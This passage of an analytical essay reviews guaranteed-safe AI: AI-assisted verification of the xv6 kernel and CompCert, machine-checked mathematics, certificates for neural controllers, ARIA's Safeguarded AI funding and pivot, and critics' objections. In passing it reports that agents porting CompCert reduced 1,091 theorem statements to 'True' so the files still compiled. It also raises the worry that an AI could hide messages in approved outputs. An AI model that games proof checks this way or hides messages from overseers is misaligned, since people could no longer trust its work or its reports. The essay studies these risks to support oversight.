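| CompCert, by hand | 42,000 lines, including the proof | Not counted separately | 3 person-years |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1,600,000 | Two authors, 102 days |
| CompCert in Lean, with AI agents | Port of 149,038 lines, including the proof | Not counted separately | One expert, about six weeks |

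The xv6 proof took two people 102 days, which is less than one person-year even if they worked on nothing else, compared with eleven person-years for the seL4 proof. The xv6 proof is also much longer relative to its kernel, with about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with 48 for seL4. This length matters less than it used to, since no person has to write or read those lines.

The comparison is rough, however. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use a mature logic for concurrent programs and an official formal model of the processor. They have not proved that the system will eventually respond or that one process cannot learn another's data, though the seL4 team proved a form of the second property. But xv6 is far more concurrent than earlier verified kernels. Porting CompCert was easier than verifying a compiler from scratch because the definitions, theorems and a complete proof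 already existed.

Verified software also used to be slow. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean compiler while keeping its correctness theorem. On 29 small test programs, code from the improved compiler ran in 11.7 per cent less time than code from the original CompCert. The same agent achieved a reduction of only 2.3 per cent with the Rocq version, but each version had only one trial, so some of the gap could be luck.

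### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the cleanest test of proof search, because the statement to be proved is usually precise before anyone starts. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved, or taken large steps towards solving, ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments and then wrote each one out in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

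OpenAI said the total tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem, which the ambiguous wording allows. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success.

The next release did include that figure. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family stands for one solved problem, the model solved about 9 per cent. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which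 cites *Scientific American*.

Most of these results were not yet machine-checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Proof checkers are designed to catch this kind of mistake. For the results that have a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

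These results show that AI can find long, original proofs at modest cost, which was in doubt when the joint paper appeared in 2024. But they do not involve a world model, and the mathematicians who posed the problems had already done most of the specification.

### Certificates for neural controllers

Sometimes the neural network has to control the machine directly, with no time for anyone to check each command. If the network is small, it may be possible to prove some properties of the network itself.

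Suppose a small network controls the cold store and has been trained to steer it toward 5 °C. Every hour it closes half the gap between the current temperature and 5 °C, so its setting is −1.5 at 8 °C and +0.5 at 4 °C. The weather and deliveries can add or subtract half a degree. If the gap is g now, it will be at most g/2 + 0.5 in an hour, which is smaller than g whenever g is above 1. Above 1 °C, the gap is therefore a simple Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that can only fall. Once the gap is 1 °C or less, it stays there. A store that starts between 4 and 8 °C will never leave that range.

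A real network would follow this rule only approximately. If its setting can be off by 0.2, the gap an hour later is at most g/2 + 0.7, so any gap above 1.4 shrinks, and the store stays between 3.6 and 8 °C. The hard part is showing that the error is at most 0.2 at every temperature in that range, not just those someone tried. With one input this is easy. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output changes along a straight line. A verifier can find the points where units switch and check the ends of each line.

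With more inputs, the number of on-and-off combinations can double with every unit, so 30 units may have about a billion. The number of physical states to check also grows with each quantity the verifier tracks. If it divides each quantity into 100 steps, two quantities give 10,000 cells and twelve give 10²⁴. Practical verifiers discard large regions at once, but they face the same growth.

For machines with several moving parts, the Lyapunov function is too hard to guess, so a second neural network learns it. The network proposes a function, and the verifier searches for a state in which that function would rise. Any such state becomes a new training example, and the process repeats. If the verifier can show that no such state exists, the function is a certificate. Dai and colleagues used a loop of this kind in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) for an inverted pendulum and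 for drones moving in two and three dimensions. The pendulum has two quantities to track, its angle and its speed, while the drone in three dimensions has twelve, three each for position, tilt, speed and rate of turn.

Twelve is a lot for this technique. Larger systems usually have to divide into parts that affect each other only weakly, each with its own small certificate. A car that steers by camera is out of reach, because its input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. This is why the fifteen simulated F-16s described earlier used a module that checked each plan rather than the networks themselves.

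### Does the help come too late?

In his 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson accepted that better AI would probably help with theorem proving. His fourth objection was that most of the difficulty lies in modelling and specification, and he saw little sign that AI would transform either soon. Even AGI, as usually defined, would only match human experts. Experts have already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biological models and brain scanning without getting near what the proposals need, so he doubted that several orders of magnitude more expert effort would be enough. He concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late.

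The results on proofs do not refute this, since he had conceded the point. They do show that major help with one of the three components arrived early. It came from a coding agent anyone could buy, and verifying a kernel did not require the unreleased models behind OpenAI's mathematics.

The evidence on specifications is thinner and leans towards Dickson. The agents wrote many of the intermediate specifications for xv6, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to lay out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the layers between the hardware and the final theorem. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. In the CompCert port, people had to give almost no technical direction, but the right specifications already existed in Rocq. Even so, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivially provable, in files that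 compiled without errors. Models that write specifications from scratch do worse, as the tests described earlier showed.

There is even less evidence about world models. The xv6 proof rests on a model of a computer. People designed the computer to follow written rules, and an industry body had already published a formal description of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of the shared memory, the disk and other devices, and found a bug in the published description. Nobody has published a formal description of this kind for a cell or a crowd.

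Dickson's argument is weakest where he says that more expert labour would not help much. An increase of several orders of magnitude should help wherever the obstacle is patient work on well-understood equations, as it often is for a power grid. It would help less with a model of how viruses enter cells, because that requires growing cells and running experiments, and extra experts cannot make the cells grow faster.

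Producing proofs faster can also help indirectly with models and specifications. Failed proofs expose some errors in specifications, and with xv6 they exposed errors in the program that years of use had not. If a proof attempt takes a few hours of computing instead of months of an expert's time, engineers can try many drafts. This works only if someone can tell whether the program, the model or the specification is at fault, which was possible with xv6 by looking at the code.

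Whether the help comes too late also depends on the danger. Verified software that keeps intruders out of a helicopter or a power station is useful against today's hackers, human or automated, and its cost has fallen sharply. For misinformation and engineered pathogens, the threats that worried Dickson most, the model and the specification are still missing, and he thought both threats were already here or would arrive very soon.

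## How much support did it receive, and what did its largest funder learn?

Most of the known money for guaranteed-safe AI came from ARIA, the British research agency, which committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed and at first directed. The programme opened its first call for proposals in April 2024, a month before the joint paper appeared. The approach already had a large funder when its proponents complained of neglect, so their complaint could only apply to other funders.

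In his 2024 plan for the programme, Dalrymple wrote that "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative safety guarantees, even compared with the rest of AI safety. He thought this was because people considered such guarantees impossible, or too slow and of too little value compared with using frontier models directly, and he designed the programme to change their minds.

### Where the £59 million was meant to go

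ARIA announced budgets for most parts of the programme when it invited proposals. ARIA (2024) gave the budget for sociotechnical work, which is research on how society should set specifications and govern the technology. ARIA published the budgets for machine learning and cybersecurity in later calls. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises research funding, listed the budgets for infrastructure and theory.

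| Area | Sum announced | Planned recipients | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (languages for models, specifications and proofs) | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 10 to 16 awards | 22 projects, 7 of them closed |
| Infrastructure and human-AI interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams | Money fully allocated |
| Sociotechnical work | £3.4m, plus £1m for a later phase | 2 to 6 teams | Six teams chosen for the £3.4m phase |
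| Machine learning | £18m | One non-profit organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | 3 to 6 building teams and one attacking team | No winners announced |

These figures don't show what ARIA has spent. They add up to £60.1 million, slightly more than the whole programme's budget, even though they leave out theory after its first year, some small grants for applications and the planning grants for machine-learning teams. Either the sums overlap or ARIA paid out less than it announced in some areas. In the 2026 plan, Ammann wrote that the £18 million had gone to "tooling", ARIA's name for the first three rows of the table. Tooling was fully funded by then, but ARIA had not yet allocated all the money for applications.

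A few award amounts are public. The University of Oxford reported £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three of the theory projects. ARIA's list of theory projects showed the smallest of the three and six others as closed in August 2026, though they may simply have finished.

The cybersecurity budget is also a maximum. ARIA expects to pay each building team £2.5 million to £3.5 million and the attacking team £2 million to £3 million. Including the attacking team, three building teams would cost £9.5 million at the lowest rates, and six would cost £24 million at the highest, which is more than ARIA has set aside.

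### How this compares with other safety funding

The next largest backer is probably LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop his "cautious scientist" AI. It launched in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations, according to press reports. Only part of its work concerns the kind of guarantees that Bengio and colleagues tried to prove.

Two British commitments help show the scale. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a press release from the government's science department (DSIT), describes the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reports extra money for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests powerful models before release.

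| Funding | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Guaranteed-safe AI and verified software | Budget from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| LawZero | About $30m | "Cautious scientist" AI | Donations reported at launch |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Alignment research in general | First 60 grants awarded in February 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | £120m on top of its existing budget | Chiefly testing | Government pledge of October 2026 |

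ARIA's programme has more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project, which covers many lines of research in eight countries. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* (2026) lists ARIA among the Alignment Project's backers. But the extra money for the AI Security Institute is about twice the budget of ARIA's whole programme, and much of the institute's work is the kind of testing that Dalrymple criticised in a 2024 plan as giving too little assurance.

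The early papers cited an estimate that total spending on AI safety was under $150 million in 2023. ARIA's £59 million, spent evenly, would come to about £17 million a year, or $22 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is about 15 per cent of the 2023 estimate. The share in 2026 must be lower if total safety spending has grown, as the British pledges suggest. Even so, 15 per cent from one funder is a lot for an approach that its proponents described as neglected.

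### How many people work on it

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work full-time on the approach. It doesn't explain how it reached this estimate, and such a wide range is probably a rough judgment, but ARIA's grants allow a crude check.

ARIA lists 25 leaders for the 22 theory projects, and 16 of the projects are based at universities, where leaders usually have other duties. If each project paid for one full-time researcher, theory alone would have employed 22 people at its peak. There were also infrastructure, interface and sociotechnical teams, so the lower end of the range looks too low for the years when the grants were running.

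If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £17 million a year pays for about 110 people. The real number would be smaller because some of the money goes to computing. In the cybersecurity call, ARIA expects each building team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle. Over seven cycles that could reach £1.4 million, about half of a typical award. Six such teams would employ at most 24 people.

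These sums suggest that several dozen people worked on this, probably fewer than a hundred. Many come from outside AI safety. The theory projects' titles mention string diagrams (a way of reasoning about connected processes with pictures), Petri nets (diagrams of how events in a system depend on one another) and probabilistic programs. These are topics in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the people who study them may not consider themselves AI safety researchers. One project, on learning theory, belongs to a separate line of alignment research, so even ARIA's total includes some work that is not guaranteed-safe AI in the narrow sense.

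"Underfunded" has not been a good description of the field's finances since 2024. The word fits its staffing better, because the field is small and a single programme that ends in 2027 pays for much of it. The clearest shortfall is in machine-learning work, because the £18 million that ARIA planned to spend on it never reached a machine-learning team.

### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so ARIA would fund tools that let experts who are not mathematicians, such as grid engineers and epidemiologists, write models and specifications. The second was that an AI system trained to meet such a specification could never compete economically. A machine-learning organisation would therefore train a controller with proven limits on its risk and show in simulation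 that it outperformed controllers without proven limits. The third was that nobody would adopt such a system, so other teams would persuade an organisation to run one in practice.

ARIA wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone signals.

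Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would create a worldwide scientific consensus that guaranteed systems were a workable route to advanced AI. The main developers could then agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until those systems had made humanity reasonably safe from rogue AI. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that this agreement could be stable, meaning that no single party would gain by leaving. This depended mainly on the wait being shorter than about 15 years and on the guaranteed systems earning more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime.

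So the programme could fail for reasons unrelated to proofs. Dalrymple's open questions also included whether strong enough participants for the machine-learning work could be found in Britain or persuaded to move there.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

ARIA first paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. In June 2025 it invited those teams and anyone else to bid for one £18 million grant. The winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

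The host had to be a non-profit organisation in Britain with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could take part as hosts only by setting up an affiliated non-profit with its own board. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applications could include up to 40 pages on organisational questions and up to 10 on technical ones.

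ARIA had a safety reason for this strictness. Dalrymple acknowledged in his plan that a method for making AI systems reliably satisfy any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. He wanted the results kept secret until a responsible board decided which to release.

The timetable was also awkward, because the machine-learning organisation would have had the finished tools for only the last few months of its grant. According to ARIA's call, the theory teams would hand over the full definition of the mathematical language in September 2026, and the software teams would finish the tools around it in August or September 2027.

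By late November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the call. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the machine-learning team was meant to develop to "come online soon by default". He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. When the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

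It is unclear how much the applicants influenced this forecast. Dalrymple linked it to the falling value of a dedicated team, not to weak applications. He also placed the conversation close to the 1 October deadline, so he may not have read the full proposals when he made the forecast. But the conditions could have left ARIA without a suitable winner even if the research had remained just as valuable.

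ARIA had partly foreseen the problem. It asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI. If general progress would account for most of the improvement, £18 million for a special team was hard to justify.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical toolkit. Dalrymple had designed it mainly for controlling physical systems, but it would now also be used to verify software and hardware and to audit groups of AI agents. He wanted to release it as open source so that AI companies could train their models on it. A model rewarded by a trusted proof checker has to be right in every case, so cheating would be much harder than with ordinary tests.

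Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall. He pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now send much of their traffic over the internet, where attackers can reach it. He also argued that ARIA had to make an impact sooner, and that results come much faster in information technology.

Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems. It let the existing small projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few of them. ARIA had intended these applications to demonstrate a way of releasing AI that would be much less risky than an ordinary chat service. That made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public. ARIA's programme page says that rapid progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not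 be made openly available". (Dual-use AI is AI that can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones.)

At about the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. ARIA said that Dalrymple chose to change roles after establishing the programme's technical foundations, and that the tooling teams' contracts and funding would stay the same. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American programme that put verified software on a helicopter. ARIA doesn't give her arrival as a reason for the turn to cybersecurity, but it cites her earlier programme as evidence that the idea can work.

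Ammann published her plan in May 2026. She attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress and the lower likelihood of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The aim is now to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The programme still ends in 2027. Dalrymple would have counted it a success if at least one organisation was running a guaranteed system in practice. Ammann wants credible demonstrations and a usable toolkit before the programme ends, and she expects the most important applications to come from other people afterwards. This is reasonable for a toolkit, but it will make the programme's success harder to judge when it ends.

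### Which reasons concern feasibility?

Only one of ARIA's reasons, the speed of AI progress, bears directly on whether the method can work, and it is partly encouraging for the method. General-purpose models had become much better at writing proofs, one of the jobs the machine-learning organisation would have done. Once a commercial coding agent could help verify an operating-system kernel, it was harder to argue for building a special model to do the same.

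But Dalrymple also wanted the organisation to train models that help scientists write world models, and to find ways of training controllers that are easy to verify. The evidence that general models will soon do these things unaided is much weaker, and the critics had always considered world modelling the harder problem. Dalrymple's own forecast covered only "many" of the needed capabilities. Dei Vilkinsons (2026), chief executive of HASH, a software company that leads the programme's work on interfaces, wrote that ARIA had stepped back from machine learning for world modelling. HASH thinks this work still matters and is investing in it, but it also sells modelling software, so it has an interest in saying so.

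The expectation that no team would win is mainly evidence about whether suitable organisations and people were available. Few groups could have set up a secure non-profit, recruited leading machine-learning researchers and found £3.6 million within a few months. A rich AI company could have done so through an affiliate, and ARIA explicitly invited this in its call. If none submitted a strong bid, that would suggest companies had little interest, but ARIA has not said who applied.

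The open availability of dangerous AI affects what guarantees are useful for, but not whether they are feasible. A verified power-grid controller, for example, would be just as feasible either way. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems placed behind it. If attackers can use equally capable systems without one, demonstrating safer deployment becomes less useful and better defences become more useful.

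International agreement is a political matter, but in Dalrymple's scheme a convincing technical demonstration was supposed to help create it. ARIA gave up on timely agreement before it had a demonstration, so it did not find out whether one would have changed minds.

ARIA never said that a world model had proved too hard to build, but its choice of cybersecurity suggests that difficulty may have been a factor. In its May 2026 call, ARIA defines "pure cyber" as operations conducted by sending bits through wires, and argues that the ways to attack a system by this route are bounded and can in principle be fully described. The definition leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and leaks through physical effects. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

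This is the kind of closed domain where even the critics expect proofs to be useful. ARIA says it made the choice because of urgency and fast feedback, and both reasons are plausible. But a world model for a computer is quicker to write than one for an epidemic partly because the task is easier. The move therefore fits the critics' view that open-ended settings are out of reach for now, although an agency in a hurry might have made the same choice without sharing that view.

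ARIA also expects difficulties in cybersecurity. It notes that the behaviour of many processors is described only in ambiguous prose documents hundreds of pages long, that specifications may be incomplete, and that threat models may miss real attacks. It is therefore paying for an attacking team.

The move also reopens the question of what counts as guaranteed-safe AI. In the online discussion of Ammann's 2025 post, one commenter said that better software security would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that it was, because a state could steal a powerful model from a company with poor security. The cybersecurity call addresses this concern, since its suggested targets include the software that runs AI models and protects their weights. It also keeps the central mechanism, in which AI writes both the code and the proof and people trust only the checker, but it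 leaves out the physical world. Without the £20 million for cybersecurity, £39 million of ARIA's budget would remain for the approach as planned in 2024, and ARIA has cancelled the largest single component of that plan.

### What the funded teams have produced

When Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" in early 2025, he said papers full of details would not persuade him. The defender who replied that it was too early to judge also said that ARIA's projects should serve as tests. The defender added that several researchers thought it right to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at formal mathematics. That last point has held up well, because AI has since become much better at it.

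The supply-chain project comes closest to a test in the physical economy. Its team, SAILS, works on medicines, where a late delivery can harm patients. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed-safe methods. HASH leads the project and is now working with companies on pilots.

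This is progress on the world model, and the interviews are a sensible way to find out what a specification should contain. But neither ARIA nor HASH reports a certificate for a supply-chain decision, or a comparison with how companies plan deliveries now. In May 2026, Vilkinsons still described proofs of safety as something HASH was excited to add to its platform. So the project has not yet produced the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

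The theory teams were to write one shared, dissertation-length document defining the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's May 2026 plan still lists these definitions as an aim, four months before the planned handover. Its reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, on proving that a large system is stable from separate proofs about its parts.

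Outside ARIA, the Shallow Review lists four outputs for the whole approach: a benchmark that tests the method on agents built from language models, an essay on formal methods and AI safety, the report of an American workshop, and the vericoding benchmark that Max Tegmark co-wrote. All four may be valuable, but none is a working system with a gatekeeper.

The machine-learning teams wrote proposals for a grant that ARIA never awarded. Under the original timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four application areas in July 2026 and expected deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. After it cancelled both the machine-learning call and the second phase of applications, no one was left to build most of those products and pilots.

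Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is therefore still fair if it means that nobody has shown the full design governing an advanced AI system in the physical world. The defence that it was too early is weaker now, since the programme had used about two-thirds of its time by late 2026. But the missing demonstrations are poor evidence that the design cannot work, because ARIA cancelled them before anyone built them.

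The cybersecurity call is a better test, because its teams will face opponents. ARIA plans eight-week cycles. A building team spends six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attacking team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the final week using both results to choose a harder target. The attackers may watch the work from the beginning. Suggested components include a verified version of the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely, where a single bug can expose millions of machines. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so critics can check whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

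There are no results yet. ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September 2026, so the first attack reports could have appeared by late October. In late 2026 ARIA still said on its programme page that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months. Some teams may already be at work. ARIA now reviews new applications every quarter and says it may make no awards in some rounds. All projects must end by November 2027, so a team that started in January 2027 would have time for only five full cycles.

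If a verified component survives those attacks, that result will rebut the charge that guaranteed-safe AI is vaporware, but only for software. The supply-chain pilots are still the closest thing to a test in the physical world.

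## Did researchers stay away from judgment or from unfamiliarity?

ARIA published its reasons for backing guaranteed-safe AI and for changing course. The many researchers who never took up the approach have published almost nothing about it, so we have to infer their reasons from the few who did comment. It helps to decide first what we would expect to see if they stayed away because of judgment, and what we would expect if they stayed away because of unfamiliarity.

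| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Critics have no background in formal methods, drop their objections once someone explains the proposal, and grow more interested as they learn more |
| Judgment | People who know formal methods well and understand the proposal still object |
| Circumstances, such as money, skills and time | People think well of the approach but work on something else, and uptake rises when proofs get cheaper even if nobody changes their mind |

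Different explanations could be true of different people, and an informed judgment can still be wrong. Advocates disagree about the cause. Steve Omohundro blames a long-standing prejudice against formal methods. In his 2024 plan, David Dalrymple blamed doubts about whether such guarantees were possible or worthwhile. Those doubts are a judgment, though people can hold them without having looked closely.

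### Who the critics are

Of the critics, Zac Hatfield-Dodds fits the unfamiliarity explanation worst. He opened his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying he quite likes formal verification. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that searches at random for inputs that break a stated property and can also use an automated prover to verify Python programs. He spent much of his doctorate on the gaps between the property people want, the specification that should ensure it, the program that implements the specification, and reality. The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI is largely about the same gaps.

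He also knew the proposal well from the drafting workshop. In a comment on the project list *Provably Safe AI*, he explained that he had declined to be a co-author because he thought the paper was uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches. But in the same comment he expressed "strong support for this research agenda" as part of a diverse portfolio. His case is good evidence that an expert can understand the proposal and reject its central claims, but not that such an expert would advise everyone to stay away.

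The commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who broadly agreed with him said they had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications. Nobody has confirmed that background, but the commenter had clearly read the post closely. The same commenter raised the questions about human psychology, and wanted Nora Ammann to say so directly if her answer was that nobody should build AI systems able to exploit it.

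One sceptic who commented on the project list had worked on provable security in cryptography, where researchers prove that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. They recalled that it took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than AI-driven attacks on society, and asked whether Omohundro had talked to any formal-methods experts who thought the necessary definitions were feasible in the near future. The commenter's own experience was more than ten years old, and they wanted to hear from people with more recent knowledge.

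Another exchange on the project list is a small test of whether explaining the proposal removes objections. A critic argued that interval methods, which track the range of values a calculation could produce, would give bounds too wide to be useful for a large language model. Omohundro agreed that simple versions exaggerate the range. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, the simplest method concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. He replied that better methods exist and that, in any case, the proof only has to cover a simpler program or control policy that the AI produces.

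After the explanation, the critic raised a different objection but kept the same opinion. The critic agreed that better bounds were possible but expected them to be hard to compute, and called Omohundro's alternative "cripplingly uncompetitive" if developers had to apply it to every potentially dangerous use.

These critics are not a representative sample. Suppose a hundred researchers ignored the approach, ninety because they had never looked at it and ten because they had looked and were not convinced. Most of the informed criticism would come from the ten. If the numbers were reversed, there might be more criticism, but it would read much the same. The criticism therefore shows that some people rejected the central claims after careful thought, but not how many. The joint paper's seventeen authors are no more representative, but five of them work mainly on formal methods or logic, so expertise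 in the subject doesn't turn everyone into a critic.

### How much of the criticism is a misreading?

Ammann concludes *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by saying that some critiques seem to come from misunderstanding and that many reservations are pretty reasonable. Her post covers eleven objections. The last column of the table is a rough classification based on her replies.

| Objection | Ammann's reply | Type |
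|---|---|---|
| The guarantee is about a model, not the world | Yes, but a cautious model can be enough | Disagreement |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions completely | The model does not need complete data | Misreading |
| Physical systems are much harder to verify than software | Yes, but AI will help people model them | Disagreement |
| Nobody can prove that a complex system will never cause harm | A proved limit on the probability also counts | Misreading |
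| Guarantees will cover only short periods | Perhaps, but short periods can be enough | Disagreement |
| An AI system could hide messages in approved outputs | Require a proof that the answer is unique | Gap with a proposed remedy |
| The specification will miss what people mean | Most other approaches have this problem too | Disagreement |
| Nobody can prove safety in an open world | Define forbidden states for each setting and leave out chatbots | Partly conceded |
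| The approach does not address the most serious risks | It does not solve everything, but it can contain dangerous AI and protect infrastructure | Disagreement |
| AI will help too late | AI assistants for modelling will come soon | Disagreement |
| Nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them | Link the proof to the machine by cryptography | Gap with a proposed remedy |

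By this count only two of the eleven are plain misreadings, and the case against the approach does not depend on them. Some critics also made mistakes that are not in the table, such as thinking that the guarantee concerns the weights of a large model. Hatfield-Dodds made that argument in his talk. In his comment on Ammann's post, he kept his objections to the world model and the specification but did not repeat this one. He said he had no time for a detailed response, so he may still hold that view.

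The last objection in the table comes from Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof has no simple way to check that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which system is answering. Dickson concluded that any guarantee about a physical system would require intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies were unlikely to accept. The difficulty is real, since Ammann acknowledges that her remedy also needs hardware that nobody has tampered with.

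A commenter on Dickson's essay accused him of attacking a straw man. The commenter thought Dickson's criticism of Max Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims was somewhat reasonable, though very uncharitable, but that he then assumed the joint paper proposed essentially the same thing. The accusation is partly fair, because Dickson wrote that most advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0 per cent, while the joint paper's definition accepts a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

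But Tegmark made the stronger claim himself in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he said he meant provable in the strong sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". Anyone who learned about the approach from him could easily have understood it as Dickson did.

Dickson in turn accuses the advocates of dismissing practical limits that engineers have understood for decades. One of his own references makes this hard to believe, at least of the joint paper. He cites *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which he calls excellent, to show how uncertainty about the world gets in the way of strong guarantees. Its lead author, Sanjit Seshia, also signed the joint paper. Seshia had written about these barriers and still thought the approach worth pursuing, so he and Dickson agree that the barriers exist but disagree about how serious they are.

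Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ammann and Ben Goldhaber for his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, said he had prepared by discussing the paper with ChatGPT instead of reading it, and the chatbot went along with his misconceptions. He was confused about important parts of the framework until his guests corrected him about half an hour into the interview. In his introduction to the episode, with that confusion cleared up, he called the framework a clear conceptual advance on testing models and training out their bad behaviour. But he still shared the critics' main doubts, saying that general-purpose world models and specifications remained large open problems.

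Someone can also agree with the critics about the approach's limits and still work on it, because people compare it with different alternatives. One commenter on Ammann's post agreed with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk. The commenter regards guaranteed-safe AI as one or more imperfect layers of protection and considers the name misleading, because "guarantee" suggests something stronger. They work on it because proofs limit the possible errors to the world model and the specification, and they think getting the specification close enough is an easier conceptual problem than those in other branches of AI safety.

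### Omohundro's history of hostility

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro traces the resistance to formal methods back to 1949, when Alan Turing first proved properties of a program. Ever since, he says, sceptics in computer science, scientific computing and cryptography have preferred "sloppy engineering". He thinks the worst moment came in 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. He says the paper set computer science back by decades, and that the attitude behind it is why so much of today's infrastructure is insecure.

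The three argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them, so they would never earn trust this way. They also argued that real programs keep changing and that specifications for them are complicated. Omohundro quotes their milder claim that "ease of formal verification should not dominate program language design".

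The argument about readers largely no longer applies because software can check proofs, and no person had to read the xv6 proof. The point about specifications still holds, and today's critics of guaranteed-safe AI make a similar point.

Omohundro's history is weak evidence of prejudice, because formal methods would also have stayed rare if they were too expensive. Shaowei Lin wants verification used across critical infrastructure, but he says in *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (2024) that it has historically been too costly for anything but the simplest or most critical subsystems. The cost of the seL4 proof supports his claim.

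The history of computer chips helps separate the two explanations. A reader of the project list noted that work on verifying hardware was already under way in the early 1980s. After a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit became notorious in the 1990s, Intel gave formal-methods researchers millions of dollars in grants. The reader explained that a company can hardly fix a chip once customers have it. Omohundro agreed that chip companies had been very supportive because errors cost them so much, and he and Tegmark had written that chip designers routinely used automated provers by 2000. If prejudice had been the main obstacle, it should have slowed chip designers too. Cost is a better explanation, because proofs were worth paying for when mistakes were expensive to repair.

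There are also some signs of unfamiliarity. When Hatfield-Dodds showed his audience the logo of Hypothesis, a popular library, only one person recognised it. A reader of the project list asked whether Dafny, one of the best-known languages for writing verified programs, was getting traction, and was surprised that its website had no examples of real companies using it. But formal verification was known in the AI safety community. In 2020 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, suggested becoming an expert in it as a promising career.

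### What specialists said in a survey

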